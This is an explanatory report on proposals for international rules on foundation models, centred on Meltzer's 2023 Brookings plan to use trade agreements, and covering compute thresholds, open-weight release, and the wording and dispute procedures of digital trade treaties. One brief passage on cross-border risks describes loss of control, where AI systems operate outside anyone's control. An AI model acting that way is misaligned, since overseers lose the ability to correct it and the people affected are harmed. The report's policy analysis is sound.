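# Proposals for international cooperation on foundation models

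## What foundation models are and why states seek joint rules

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models, but people in nearly every country use them, so no government can manage all their effects alone. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed joint rules, ranging from clauses in trade agreements to a treaty that would stop the development of the most capable models.

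### Models, weights and training compute

A group at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as the base on which others build specialised systems. Some writers use other names for much the same thing. *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (Meltzer, 2023) uses "foundational AI model", and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses "general-purpose AI".

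Foundation models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying numerical strength, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The result is a very long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy of it and enough hardware can run the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training, the first stage, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a particular job such as reading radiological images, can take far less computing.

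Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip that performed a million billion operations per second would need nearly 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days.

The definition of a foundation model is imprecise, which becomes a problem when someone tries to write it into a rule. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on safety rules for advanced models, suggests that data is "broad" if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, as a large collection of web text does but weather records do not. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets three conditions without numerical thresholds. The model must be trained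 on a broad data set, be designed for generality of output, and be adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time. Capability is hard to measure in a statute, so California uses training compute instead and sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those the developer uses for fine-tuning and other modifications. A fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly because the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. If that continues, a threshold that only the largest model reaches today will be one twenty-fifth of the largest model's training compute in two years. Under the California law, a state agency reviews the definition every year.

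### Access through a server and access by download

In the more controlled arrangement, the weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface and receive answers, but never possess the model. The developer can watch for abuse, block a customer, fix a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off. The alternative is to publish the weights, so that anyone with sufficient hardware can run the model privately and modify it. This makes the model "open-weight" but not necessarily open source, since the developer may keep the training data and code secret. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven grades of access, from fully closed to fully open, but the most important step for relations between states is the release of the weights.

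The Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). On 27 July it released the model's weights, which allowed customers to run K3 without using Moonshot's servers (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites an independent ranking that placed K3 third in the world, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

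The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) notes that the US government abruptly withdrew the Fable and Mythos models made by Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, a month before K3 appeared. They came back on 1 July. No government could now withdraw Kimi K3 in the same way. Websites that host its files can delete them, which would deter casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues explain, nobody can recall the copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make those people install a fix.

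### What makes them an international matter

States seek joint rules partly because so many people use the same few models. OpenAI alone serves around one billion people, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so a decision about one of its models takes effect in many countries at once. Other companies also build products on these models. Bommasani and colleagues warned that every system adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects, so a mistake in one laboratory can affect courts, clinics and schools that have never dealt with that laboratory.

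Weights are also very easy to move. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), most of which are weights. At one byte per parameter, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A thief could therefore take a closed model across a border as easily as someone could download an open one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers. This method, called distillation, passes on some of the stronger model's abilities without copying its weights.

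Whether publishing a model's weights is a danger or a benefit depends partly on whose interests are considered. Countries without a frontier developer gain models that they can run on their own machines and adapt to their own languages. Xinhua, citing the hosting platform Hugging Face, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the platform's downloads over the past year. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) write that a release can empower criminals and adversarial states, among others, but they found no compelling evidence at the time that any major company had released an open model that it clearly should have held back. They called that judgement tentative, and the models they considered were much weaker than Kimi K3.

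Chips are easier to control than model weights because they can't be sent over the internet and only a few companies supply the most advanced ones. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022, and Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher quoted by Krywko, says the shortage constrains Chinese laboratories. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. States that control the supply of chips can therefore influence who trains a frontier model. They have less influence over who uses one after its weights are public, although a model the size of Kimi K3 still needs powerful hardware to run.

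Finally, an army can use the same model that a company sells to offices. A model that can find faults in software is useful to both programmers and attackers, and nothing in its weights identifies it as a civilian product.

### Problems that cross borders

For joint rules, it helps to separate "AI risk" into four problems, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, an agreement between two governments to accept each other's safety audits saves exporters money but does not hinder a criminal who has downloaded a model.

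Conflicting national rules are the most ordinary problem. One state might demand to see an AI product's source code before allowing its sale, while the developer's home state protects that code as a trade secret. The developer must then either disclose the code or forgo sales in the first state. Meltzer lists such spillovers as a reason for cooperation, along with harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

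Most governments would like to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing foundation models. But a gang could download a model in one country, remove its safeguards in a second and use it to break into hospital computers in a third. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations, and that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after failing to rule out that the models could help novices make biological weapons.

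Accidents and loss of human control can happen without anyone intending harm. A fault in one widely used model might cause medical software in a dozen countries to give the same wrong advice. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A state's own precautions would give it little protection if a system built carelessly elsewhere caused damage worldwide.

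Military use is the hardest to fit under a common rule, since one state may intend the harm that another suffers. An army could take a model that a company published for programmers and use it to find weak points in a neighbour's power grid. Lawmakers may also leave out state activity on purpose. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, which would include that of the armed forces.

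The usual argument against leaving each state to legislate for itself is that a state may hesitate to restrain its own developers while its rivals press ahead, since doing so may put it at a strategic disadvantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument, and reports that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be backing away from stricter proposals because each government feared falling behind the other. The paper cites arms control, and the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, as reasons for some hope. However, cooperation after those two crises is little evidence of whether rivals would agree before a severe shock.

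### What to ask of a proposal

Any plan for joint rules has to specify who joins, which models and uses it covers, how to check that members comply, and what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

California's law is domestic, but it shows what a complete set of rules looks like. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and report on new models. Any frontier developer must notify a state office within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Violations can bring civil penalties. An international arrangement starts without these institutions, so its members have to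 agree on which office receives reports and who can impose penalties.

A commitment is voluntary if a party can drop it without breaking any law, and binding if a law or treaty obliges the party to keep it. A voluntary commitment can later become binding. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management of this kind as voluntary. California now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a document. Brookings calls the law an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. A binding commitment between states guarantees less than one under domestic law, because a treaty can oblige its members without providing for inspectors or penalties.

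Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping the rules, and enforcement is what the others do to a party that has broken them. For example, inspectors might verify compliance by comparing a company's records with the activity of its data centre, and governments might then enforce the rules by cutting off its supply of chips. The two can overlap in practice, because an agreement may treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if verification proved that a developer stayed below a compute limit, this would not show that the limit makes anyone safer.

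### The main proposals

Five positions recur in the debate.

- States could write AI commitments into free trade agreements and into digital economy agreements, which are treaties on data flows, digital trade and, increasingly, AI; this is Meltzer's proposal.
- Existing forums, such as the G7 group of large economies and the bodies that set technical standards, could divide the work among themselves and build on each other's results without a single authority above them.
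- All states could join one universal body, either within the United Nations or on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.
- Governments could conclude a treaty that limits or halts the development of frontier models.
- The United States could concentrate on keeping its lead and agree with China on only a few narrow safeguards.

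## What Meltzer's 2023 Brookings paper proposes

In November 2023 Joshua Meltzer, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution and former Australian trade negotiator, proposed that states use trade policy to bring their rules on foundation models closer together. Governments would try out common practices in forums such as the G7, then write the results into free trade and digital economy agreements, without creating a new organisation.

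### Origins and funding

The idea grew out of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a research institute in Brussels, set up in 2019. The forum began as a dialogue between officials and experts from Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and later added Australia, Japan and Singapore. The seven governments represented almost half of world output. After eight roundtables, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2021) made fifteen recommendations in *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*.

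The 2023 paper repeats several proposals from the 2021 report: a shared approach to regulating by risk, compatible audits, common requirements for government purchases, and trade rules on standards that cover services as well as goods. The 2021 report also listed "an AI trade agreement" as a topic for later discussion. Meltzer's 2023 paper describes much of what such an agreement could contain, with a focus on foundation models.

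Brookings discloses that IBM and google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, gave money to its Global Economy and Development programme. It also lists Meta, PwC, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs as donors mentioned in the paper. Google and Meta build foundation models, while PwC, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs are the sources of Meltzer's main estimates of AI's economic benefits. Goldman Sachs put the possible gain at 7 percent of global output, and McKinsey at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. Brookings states that the conclusions are the author's own, and the disclosure is no evidence that the funders influenced them. The funding is still relevant because free data flows, protected source code and easier trade in cloud services would all help companies like these.

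Meltzer gave a more mixed forecast for trade in a companion journal article, *The Impact of Foundational AI on International Trade, Services and Supply Chains* (2024). Automating white-collar work could reduce trade where companies bring the jobs home, while higher productivity could create new trade in services.

### The argument

Meltzer expects governments to regulate AI at home first, and in different ways. He calls the amount of risk a society will accept "a core expression of sovereignty". He therefore aims for interoperability rather than a single global rulebook, so that a company that has met one country's rules needs little extra work to meet another's.

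Meltzer argues that without cooperation, each country's rules create costs for the others. Kerry and colleagues had explained that a developer may have to build a different version of its model for each market, and collect and store its data differently too. Small firms suffer most because they have fewer sales over which to spread the expense. Meltzer adds that one country's regulation can also increase AI risk elsewhere, but he explains the commercial costs much more fully. He does not estimate those costs. The paper's large figures are for the benefits of AI, not for how much of those benefits a country would lose through mismatched rules.

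Meltzer points out that trade agreements already contain commitments that matter for AI. The CPTPP, a Pacific agreement, and the USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, both protect the flow of data across borders. They also limit requirements to keep data on servers inside a country (data localisation) and stop governments from demanding source code as a condition of entering a market. Under the USMCA, however, a regulator or court can still demand source code for a specific investigation. RCEP, a large Asian trade agreement, gives governments much more room to restrict data because its exception follows a World Trade Organization clause on national security.

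Trade agreements already address AI, as Meltzer says, but their firmest commitments concern data and code. The clauses that mention AI by name are weaker and mostly commit states to cooperate. Parties to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore founded, agreed to "endeavor to promote" ethical governance frameworks. Australia and Singapore agreed to share research and industry practice. The agreement between New Zealand and the United Kingdom goes further than other free trade agreements, in Meltzer's account, and includes a commitment to regulate AI according to risk.

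Economic forums have meanwhile produced more detailed work on AI. The US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a regular meeting of American and European officials, published a list of 65 AI terms in May 2023 so that both sides would mean the same thing by words such as "accuracy" and "resilience". Meltzer proposes that governments use such forums to share experience and test new forms of cooperation, then turn the successful results into commitments in trade agreements.

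In July 2023, large American technology companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish reports on their safety procedures and share information about emerging risks. The G7 based an international code of conduct on those promises and released it on 30 October. Meltzer proposes putting the code into trade agreements as the next step.

Meltzer's premises make a good case for coordination, but they do not show that trade agreements are the best place for it. Regulators could exchange lessons without a treaty, and companies can follow an international standard voluntarily. A trade agreement adds a legal obligation, sometimes with a procedure for settling disputes, but it may also fix a rule in place while the technology is still changing quickly. Meltzer proposes letting the forums experiment first, though he doesn't specify how long a practice should work well before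 it goes into a treaty.

### Why the G7 rather than the WTO or the G20

Meltzer considers the G7 the most likely place for effective talks. AI has been on its agenda since 2016, and its members have much of the world's computing capacity, AI talent and technology companies. The European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, also take part. Each year's host invites some other governments. He accepts that the group is not globally inclusive.

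The Trade and Technology Council might move faster and go into more detail, since it has only two sides and a narrow agenda. For the same reason, its decisions would have less influence on the rest of the world. Meltzer also thinks its government-to-government format will limit its relevance.

The G20 is a wider group of large economies that includes China and Russia. Meltzer expects tensions with those two countries to prevent it from playing an effective role in the foreseeable future. He has similar doubts about the WTO because of rivalry over AI and the organisation's general difficulty in agreeing on new issues. WTO rules also predate the modern internet. He still sees some value in the WTO negotiations on electronic commerce, which include China, because they could produce commitments on data flows and source code.

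A G7 agreement is therefore quicker to reach than one with wider membership. It can cover most of the companies that led the field in 2023, but it leaves out China and most of the countries that use foundation models without building them. Meltzer thinks having many separate forums may be an advantage because different groups of countries can form around different problems, a view he and colleagues developed in a 2025 Brookings article. He concedes that some governments are left out, that forums repeat each other's work and that progress in one often fails to reach another.

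### What states would promise

Meltzer doubts that the WTO can negotiate much on AI, but he models two of his main proposed commitments on existing WTO agreements.

#### Regulation based on risk assessment

One model is the WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and the health of animals and plants. Article 5 requires members to base their measures on an assessment of the risks to life or health, taking into account the techniques that international organisations have developed. David Victor, of the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that countries start from international standards but may choose their own level of protection, provided they rely on scientific risk assessment, treat comparable situations alike and restrict trade no more than necessary. For example, a country could set a very low limit for a pesticide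 on fruit, but it would need evidence of the pesticide's danger and could not apply the limit only to imported fruit.

For AI, a government would assess the risks before regulating and specify which harms it wanted to prevent. It would still decide how much risk to accept. If its rules were more restrictive than that level of risk required, it would have to explain why. This duty is weaker than the one in the food agreement, which forbids unnecessarily restrictive measures.

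Meltzer also proposes that trade agreements refer to the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as a guide for organisations. He considers it a strong candidate because it already draws on international standards. Other governments might hesitate to write it into a treaty, since a US agency wrote it and can revise it.

The comparison with food is imperfect because an inspector can test fruit for a known pesticide, whereas Meltzer notes that a foundation model's developer may not foresee what customers will build with it. Assessing the model alone can therefore miss harms that arise from a particular use. The commitment seems better suited to a finished product, such as software that reads X-rays, than to the general model it is built on.

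#### Regulation based on international standards

International standards are technical or management rules that experts and national delegations negotiate in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). One joint ISO/IEC standard defines AI terms, and another explains how organisations should manage AI risks. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires companies to follow them, but they often acquire legal weight. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company that follows the relevant standards is presumed to have complied with the law.

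The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on international standards, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement applies only to goods, so it covers an AI program built into a scanner that a hospital buys, but not the same program when the hospital sends images to it over the internet, because the hospital is then buying a service. Many companies sell AI as a service, so Meltzer wants new agreements to extend the obligation to services. A national rule based on an international standard would also be presumed consistent with the trade agreement.

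Meltzer admits that governments could still find reasons to depart from international standards. The ISO/IEC work on risk addresses whether an AI system operates consistently with an organisation's own standards, whereas the EU also considers how the system affects people's fundamental rights. European standards bodies might therefore reasonably decide the international text is not enough and write their own. Meltzer proposes requiring an open process, a chance for everyone affected to comment, and written reasons from the regulator. These requirements would make a protectionist excuse easier to recognise, but a determined government could still use one.

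This commitment would also bring China back into the process, because its delegates to ISO, where each country has one vote, would help to write the standards that Meltzer's trade agreements would adopt. Kerry and colleagues reported, on anecdotal evidence, that the voting rule and the emphasis on technical expertise had so far kept China from dominating the work on AI. They recommended that the seven governments encourage Chinese participation, but also agree on consequences for anyone who used the standards bodies to stall progress.

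#### Mutual recognition of tests and audits

Conformity assessment means testing or auditing a product, service or organisation against a rule. In a mutual recognition agreement, states promise to accept each other's assessments. The importing country keeps its own rules, but an approved body in the exporting country can check whether the product meets them, so the exporter doesn't have to pay for a second test.

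Foundation models complicate this because there are several things to audit. Meltzer suggests that auditors may need to examine the developer's management, then the model and its training data, and finally the applications that other companies build on it. Governments would have to agree on who qualifies as an auditor and what an audit report must contain. In 2023 they were far from doing so. The agreement between Australia and Singapore, which Meltzer cites as an example of early progress, committed them only to "endeavor" to exchange information on conformity assessment.

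Meltzer asks states to recognise each other's audits. The safety of this arrangement would depend heavily on how carefully each government approved its auditors, since one careless auditor could let a faulty product into every partner's market. The equivalence rule in the food agreement goes further and would carry more risk. It requires an importing country to accept foreign safety measures that differ from its own if the exporter objectively shows that they achieve the same level of protection.

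#### Government purchases

Governments buy a lot of software, so they can influence developers as customers. Meltzer proposes that they base AI contracts on international standards and treat foreign and domestic suppliers alike. They could also put the G7 code into their contracts. Companies that wanted the contracts would then have to follow the code even if no law required it. Kerry and colleagues made a similar recommendation in 2021 and expressly left AI in weapons systems to a separate track.

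#### Computing power and data

Some of the commitments aim to spread the benefits of AI. Meltzer wants states to lower barriers to computer hardware, cloud services and data, so that more countries can develop and run foundation models. His examples of barriers are Turkey's ban on public institutions using cloud services and South Korea's security requirements for cloud providers. States would also agree to look for ways to expand access to AI in other countries.

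This part of the plan conflicts with American policy towards China. Meltzer notes that US controls on advanced chips are reducing trade in the equipment foundation models need, but he does not propose lifting them. In practice, the lower barriers would apply among the states that signed the agreements, and a country caught between the United States and China might gain little.

#### The G7 code of conduct

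Meltzer suggests that trade agreements should refer to the G7 code as a set of steps for every developer of foundation models, whether a company or a government. The code's provisions on sharing information and disclosing risk management policies could then become binding. Governments would also need to agree on what developers should report and in what form, or the reports from different countries would be hard to compare.

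Still, a treaty binds the states that sign it, so each government would need a law, a licence or a contract to make its own companies comply. The parties would also have to decide whether the treaty covered only the 2023 code or later versions as well. An obligation tied to the 2023 code could soon be out of date, but including later versions could let a few G7 governments change the duties of countries that had no part in the decision.

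### Which risks the commitments address

Meltzer matches his commitments to six kinds of risk.

| Risk | Example | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | A model repeats biases in its training data or misunderstands a dialect | International standards, recognition of audits, procurement rules, G7 code, privacy law, ethical principles, shared practice on data |
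| Security and privacy | A model reveals personal information or explains how to build a bomb | International standards, procurement rules, G7 code, privacy law, OECD principles on government access to personal data |
| Misinformation | A model makes a false statement, or someone uses it to produce propaganda | G7 code, cooperation on misinformation |
| Unexplained results | Nobody can tell why a model gave a particular answer | International standards, recognition of audits, work on technical solutions |
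| Measuring risk and accountability | A developer cannot foresee how a customer will use its model | Risk assessment, international standards, NIST framework, G7 code |
| Copyright infringement | A model's output closely resembles a protected work | Exchange of information about national laws |

Meltzer lists international standards as a response to four of the six risks, so much of the plan depends on standards that were still incomplete in 2023. For copyright, states would only tell each other how their laws were developing. Meltzer also discusses the danger that people will trust a model too much, for example when seeking a diagnosis, but he doesn't list this risk separately or propose a commitment specific to it.

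The security commitments look the least adequate. Standards and procurement rules may lead companies to build better safeguards, but they do nothing about models that criminals have already downloaded.

### A medical model sold from Singapore to Britain

Suppose a company in Singapore has adapted a foundation model to look for signs of cancer in chest scans. British hospitals send it scans through an application programming interface (API) and receive reports. Suominen (2026), in a report on Canada's trade in AI, calls this kind of sale "mode 1", or cross-border supply, in which neither the company nor its staff moves to the customer's country. Suppose also that Singapore and the United Kingdom have an agreement containing all of Meltzer's commitments.

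British regulators are considering a rule that a doctor must check every scan the model has marked as clear. The commitment on risk assessment would require them to identify the harm, here a missed cancer, and assess how likely it is. They could then decide that even a few missed cancers a year were too many and adopt the rule. The company could read the assessment and challenge its reasoning, but would have no right to a looser rule.

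The regulators also want the company to document how it manages risks. If they base their requirements on the ISO/IEC standard, the company can prepare one set of documents for Britain and other countries that use it. Without the extension to services, the WTO agreement would not oblige Britain to base its requirements on the standard, because the hospitals are buying a service. Britain could still ask for more than the standard requires, such as evidence that the model works equally well for all the ethnic groups its hospitals serve.

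An approved auditor in Singapore could then test the model against the British requirements, and Britain would accept the report, so the company would not need a second audit. The model would still have to meet those requirements, and approval under Singapore's own rules would not be enough.

The purchasing rules would matter too, since most British hospitals are public. A hospital trust could demand that suppliers follow international standards and the G7 code, but could not reserve the contract for a British company. The promises on data would stop Britain from requiring scans to stay on British servers unless it could justify the restriction under an exception, such as one for protecting patients' privacy. The supplier would normally keep its source code secret, but if the agreement followed the USMCA, a regulator investigating a series of wrong diagnoses could demand it.

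The arrangement is harder to apply to the G7 code. If the Singaporean company trained the foundation model itself, Singapore could make it follow the code. But the company more probably adapted a model from a larger developer, perhaps in the United States, and an agreement between Singapore and Britain would not oblige the American government to impose anything on that developer. The auditor might need information about the original training data and be unable to get it. Meltzer recognises that outside parties may need access to the underlying model. A wider agreement including the developer's home state would make this access easier to arrange.

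The outcome would also change if a hospital downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own computers. British rules on medical software could still apply to the hospital. However, there might be no foreign supplier to audit and no continuing cross-border service, so most of the trade commitments would barely apply. Meltzer wrote mainly about models that companies offer through APIs, and the plan fits those models best.

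### What the proposal leaves out

The paper covers foundation models in general, including large language models, and sets no minimum level of training compute or capability. It deals with commercial products and with governments as regulators and customers. The obligations it proposes would apply only to the states that signed a particular agreement.

Meltzer sets aside AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match those of humans, particularly if the system becomes more capable than people. He also excludes the use of AI for national security and related cybersecurity problems. He writes that these subjects are being discussed in other forums and trade agreements, and that the G7 and the US-EU council "may not be well suited" to them. His plan therefore offers no specific answer to loss of control or to an arms race. He does touch on national security at one point, where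 he wants trade agreements to mention the OECD's principles on when police and intelligence agencies may obtain personal data from companies. This would concern access to data and would not limit an army's use of a model.

Meltzer also leaves open how to involve China, calling the question "clearly important" but beyond the paper's scope. He had addressed part of it ten months earlier in *Can Democracies Cooperate with China on AI Research?* (Sheehan, Kerry and Meltzer, 2023), which examined research ties between China and democratic countries. According to a Brookings summary, the United States and China had become each other's largest partners in AI research. Sheehan, Kerry and Meltzer advised governments and universities to weigh the risks of each kind of collaboration, which they thought would often not require a complete break.

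Their advice was stricter than the word "rebalancing" may suggest. According to Science|Business' *US report urges democratic countries to clamp down on AI research links* (2023), they proposed that universities consider screening out high-risk students, such as members of the Chinese Communist Party, which has nearly 100 million members. They also wanted institutions to review partnerships with seven Chinese universities with strong military ties. International conferences would stay open. They argued that the United States needed its allies to take similar steps because Chinese researchers could otherwise turn to partners in Europe. Holger Hoos, an AI professor in Germany, called the approach "US-centric" and said Europe would do better to invest in its own technology than to limit exchange.

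In a 2024 article for the Hinrich Foundation, which works on trade policy, Meltzer argued that governments should look for ways to cooperate with China on AI. He said it might be best to start with individual issues where their interests should align. His example was the use of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, which his plan for trade agreements does not cover.

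## How trade agreements would bind states, and what has happened since 2023

Meltzer describes in detail what states would promise each other but hardly discusses what would happen if a state broke its promise. Existing trade agreements fill much of that gap. They usually let a government file a formal complaint against another member and, if the complaint succeeds but the other member still doesn't comply, withdraw some of the benefits it had granted. How useful this procedure is for AI depends on how firmly the agreement words the commitment.

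### From a complaint to withdrawn benefits

Only governments can bring a case. A company that objects to a foreign rule has to persuade its own government to complain, as does a citizen who believes a foreign government has neglected its duties.

The UK government's *Chapter 31* (2022), the dispute chapter of the free trade agreement between New Zealand and the United Kingdom, sets out a typical procedure. Suppose Britain shuts a New Zealand company's AI translation service out of its market, and New Zealand thinks this breaks the agreement. New Zealand sends a written request for consultations that identifies the British measure and the legal basis for the complaint. Britain must reply within seven days and begin talks within 30. The talks are confidential. They end 60 days after Britain receives the request, unless the two governments agree otherwise.

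If the talks fail, New Zealand can ask for a panel of three arbitrators. Each government appoints one, and they agree on a chair who comes from neither country. If a seat is still empty after 30 days, either government can ask the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration to fill it. The panel then has 130 days to write an initial report and another 30 to issue the final one, which is binding. If New Zealand wins, Britain must remove the inconsistency. If it cannot do so immediately, it gets a "reasonable period", which can be up to 15 months if the panel has to set it. The same panel decides any dispute about whether Britain has complied.

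If Britain still has not complied, New Zealand can ask for compensation. If 20 days of talks produce no deal, it may announce that it will suspend trade concessions equal in value to the harm, and begin the suspension 20 days later. It should first try to suspend concessions in the sector where the breach occurred. If that would be impractical or ineffective, it can choose another sector, for example by raising its tariffs on British cars. The suspension ends when Britain complies or the two governments settle.

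If both sides use the full time allowed at each stage, the process takes a little over two years from the first letter to the first withdrawn concession, or longer if Britain contests the size of the suspension. That delay may be tolerable in a dispute about a product such as cheese, but a foundation model could be long out of date by then.

The *Text of the DEPA* from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry sets out a similar procedure for the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA). Its tribunal has 150 days for the initial report, and the guideline for compliance is again 15 months. But a footnote allows a winning government to suspend only benefits under the DEPA itself, which deals with matters such as electronic invoices and digital identities and contains no tariff cuts on cars or cheese. A purely digital agreement is easier to negotiate than a full trade agreement, but its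 members have less to lose if they break it.

### What the AI clauses require

In treaty language, "shall" creates a duty, "shall endeavour" creates a duty to try, and "recognise" records a shared opinion without obliging anyone to act on it. The weaker forms appear often in the three agreements that Meltzer discusses most. The wording below comes from the DEPA, the *Australia-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), and the UK government's *Chapter 15* (2022), which is the digital trade chapter of the New Zealand-UK agreement.

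| Agreement | Operative words | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| DEPA, Article 8.2 | "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" | An effort |
| DEPA, Article 8.2 | "shall endeavour to take into consideration" international principles | An effort |
| Australia-Singapore, Article 31 | "shall cooperate, in accordance with their respective relevant policies" | Cooperation, within limits that each government sets |
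| Australia-Singapore, Article 31 | "shall endeavour to" collaborate on and promote AI governance frameworks | An effort |
| New Zealand-UK, Article 15.19 | "shall endeavour to develop governance and policy frameworks" | An effort |
| New Zealand-UK, Article 15.19 | "recognise the importance of" risk-based or outcome-based regulation | Nothing specific |
| New Zealand-UK, Article 15.19 | "shall cooperate, as appropriate" | Cooperation, with wide discretion |

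The New Zealand-UK text is therefore weaker on risk-based regulation than Meltzer's account of it suggests. Under the article's one firmer sentence, the two governments "shall take into consideration relevant international frameworks" when they take coordinated action on emerging technologies, but they can still reject those frameworks.

None of the three clauses requires anyone to test a model, report an accident or keep a dangerous product off the market. A government might break them by making no effort at all or by refusing every request to cooperate, but it would not break them by adopting a bad framework. Australia and Singapore put some of their practical cooperation outside the treaty, in a memorandum on AI that DFAT's *Australia and Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* lists among several such documents.

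Weak wording is likely a bigger obstacle to enforcing the AI articles in these three agreements than any gap in the dispute procedures, because a panel would find very little to enforce. The DEPA exempts four articles from arbitration, including those on data flows and the location of computer servers, but not its AI article. A member could therefore take another to arbitration under the DEPA for failing to "endeavour" on AI, but not for breaking the much firmer promise to let data cross borders. The New Zealand-UK dispute procedure covers the whole agreement unless otherwise provided, and the digital chapter contains no exemption. The Australia-Singapore text replaced a chapter of an older free trade agreement that has its own dispute chapter, and the text's AI article contains no exemption.

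Meltzer's proposed commitments would need much stronger verbs. If governments promised that they "shall base" AI rules on a risk assessment, a panel could check whether the assessment exists and supports the rule. His commitments on government purchases would also have to go somewhere other than a digital chapter, because the Australia-Singapore digital chapter excludes procurement entirely and the New Zealand-UK chapter excludes nearly all of it.

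### Exceptions for public policy and security

A government that has broken a rule in an agreement can still win a dispute if an exception covers what it did. Both the DEPA and the Australia-Singapore agreement take their general exceptions from Article XX of the WTO's agreement on goods and Article XIV of its agreement on services. These exceptions allow measures that are necessary to protect public morals or human life and health, or to enforce other laws, such as those on privacy and fraud.

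Besides checking that a measure has a legitimate aim, WTO panels ask how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. The government must also apply the measure without arbitrary discrimination. For example, a country might ban foreign chatbots from giving medical advice because they make dangerous mistakes, but let its own companies keep selling chatbots that make the same mistakes. Protecting health is a legitimate aim, but the ban would probably fail because it discriminates. If the country applied the same accuracy test to every chatbot, it would have a good defence.

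A further exception in the data clauses lets a government restrict data transfers for a "legitimate public policy objective" if the restrictions do not discriminate unjustifiably and go no further than the objective requires.

The security exception is much looser. Under the DEPA, a member may take any measure "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and may withhold information if it determines that disclosure would harm them. The words "it considers" leave most of the judgement to that government. The DEPA also does not list the circumstances in which a member may use the exception, whereas the WTO's older security exceptions tie most such measures to listed circumstances, such as war or trade in nuclear materials. A WTO panel held in 2019 that it could check whether those circumstances existed.

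For foundation models, this would allow a state to block a foreign model it regarded as a threat, or to keep quiet about a serious accident. A duty to share information about dangerous capabilities, which Meltzer wants to take from the G7 code, would therefore be weakest for the most dangerous ones.

### Whether a regulator could inspect a model

Article 28 of the Australia-Singapore agreement bars each government from demanding access to source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by a person or company of the other country. The article makes an exception for a government agency, regulator or court that needs the code for an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or legal proceeding, but whoever receives the code must protect it from unauthorised disclosure. A government may also require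 a company to change its code to comply with the law.

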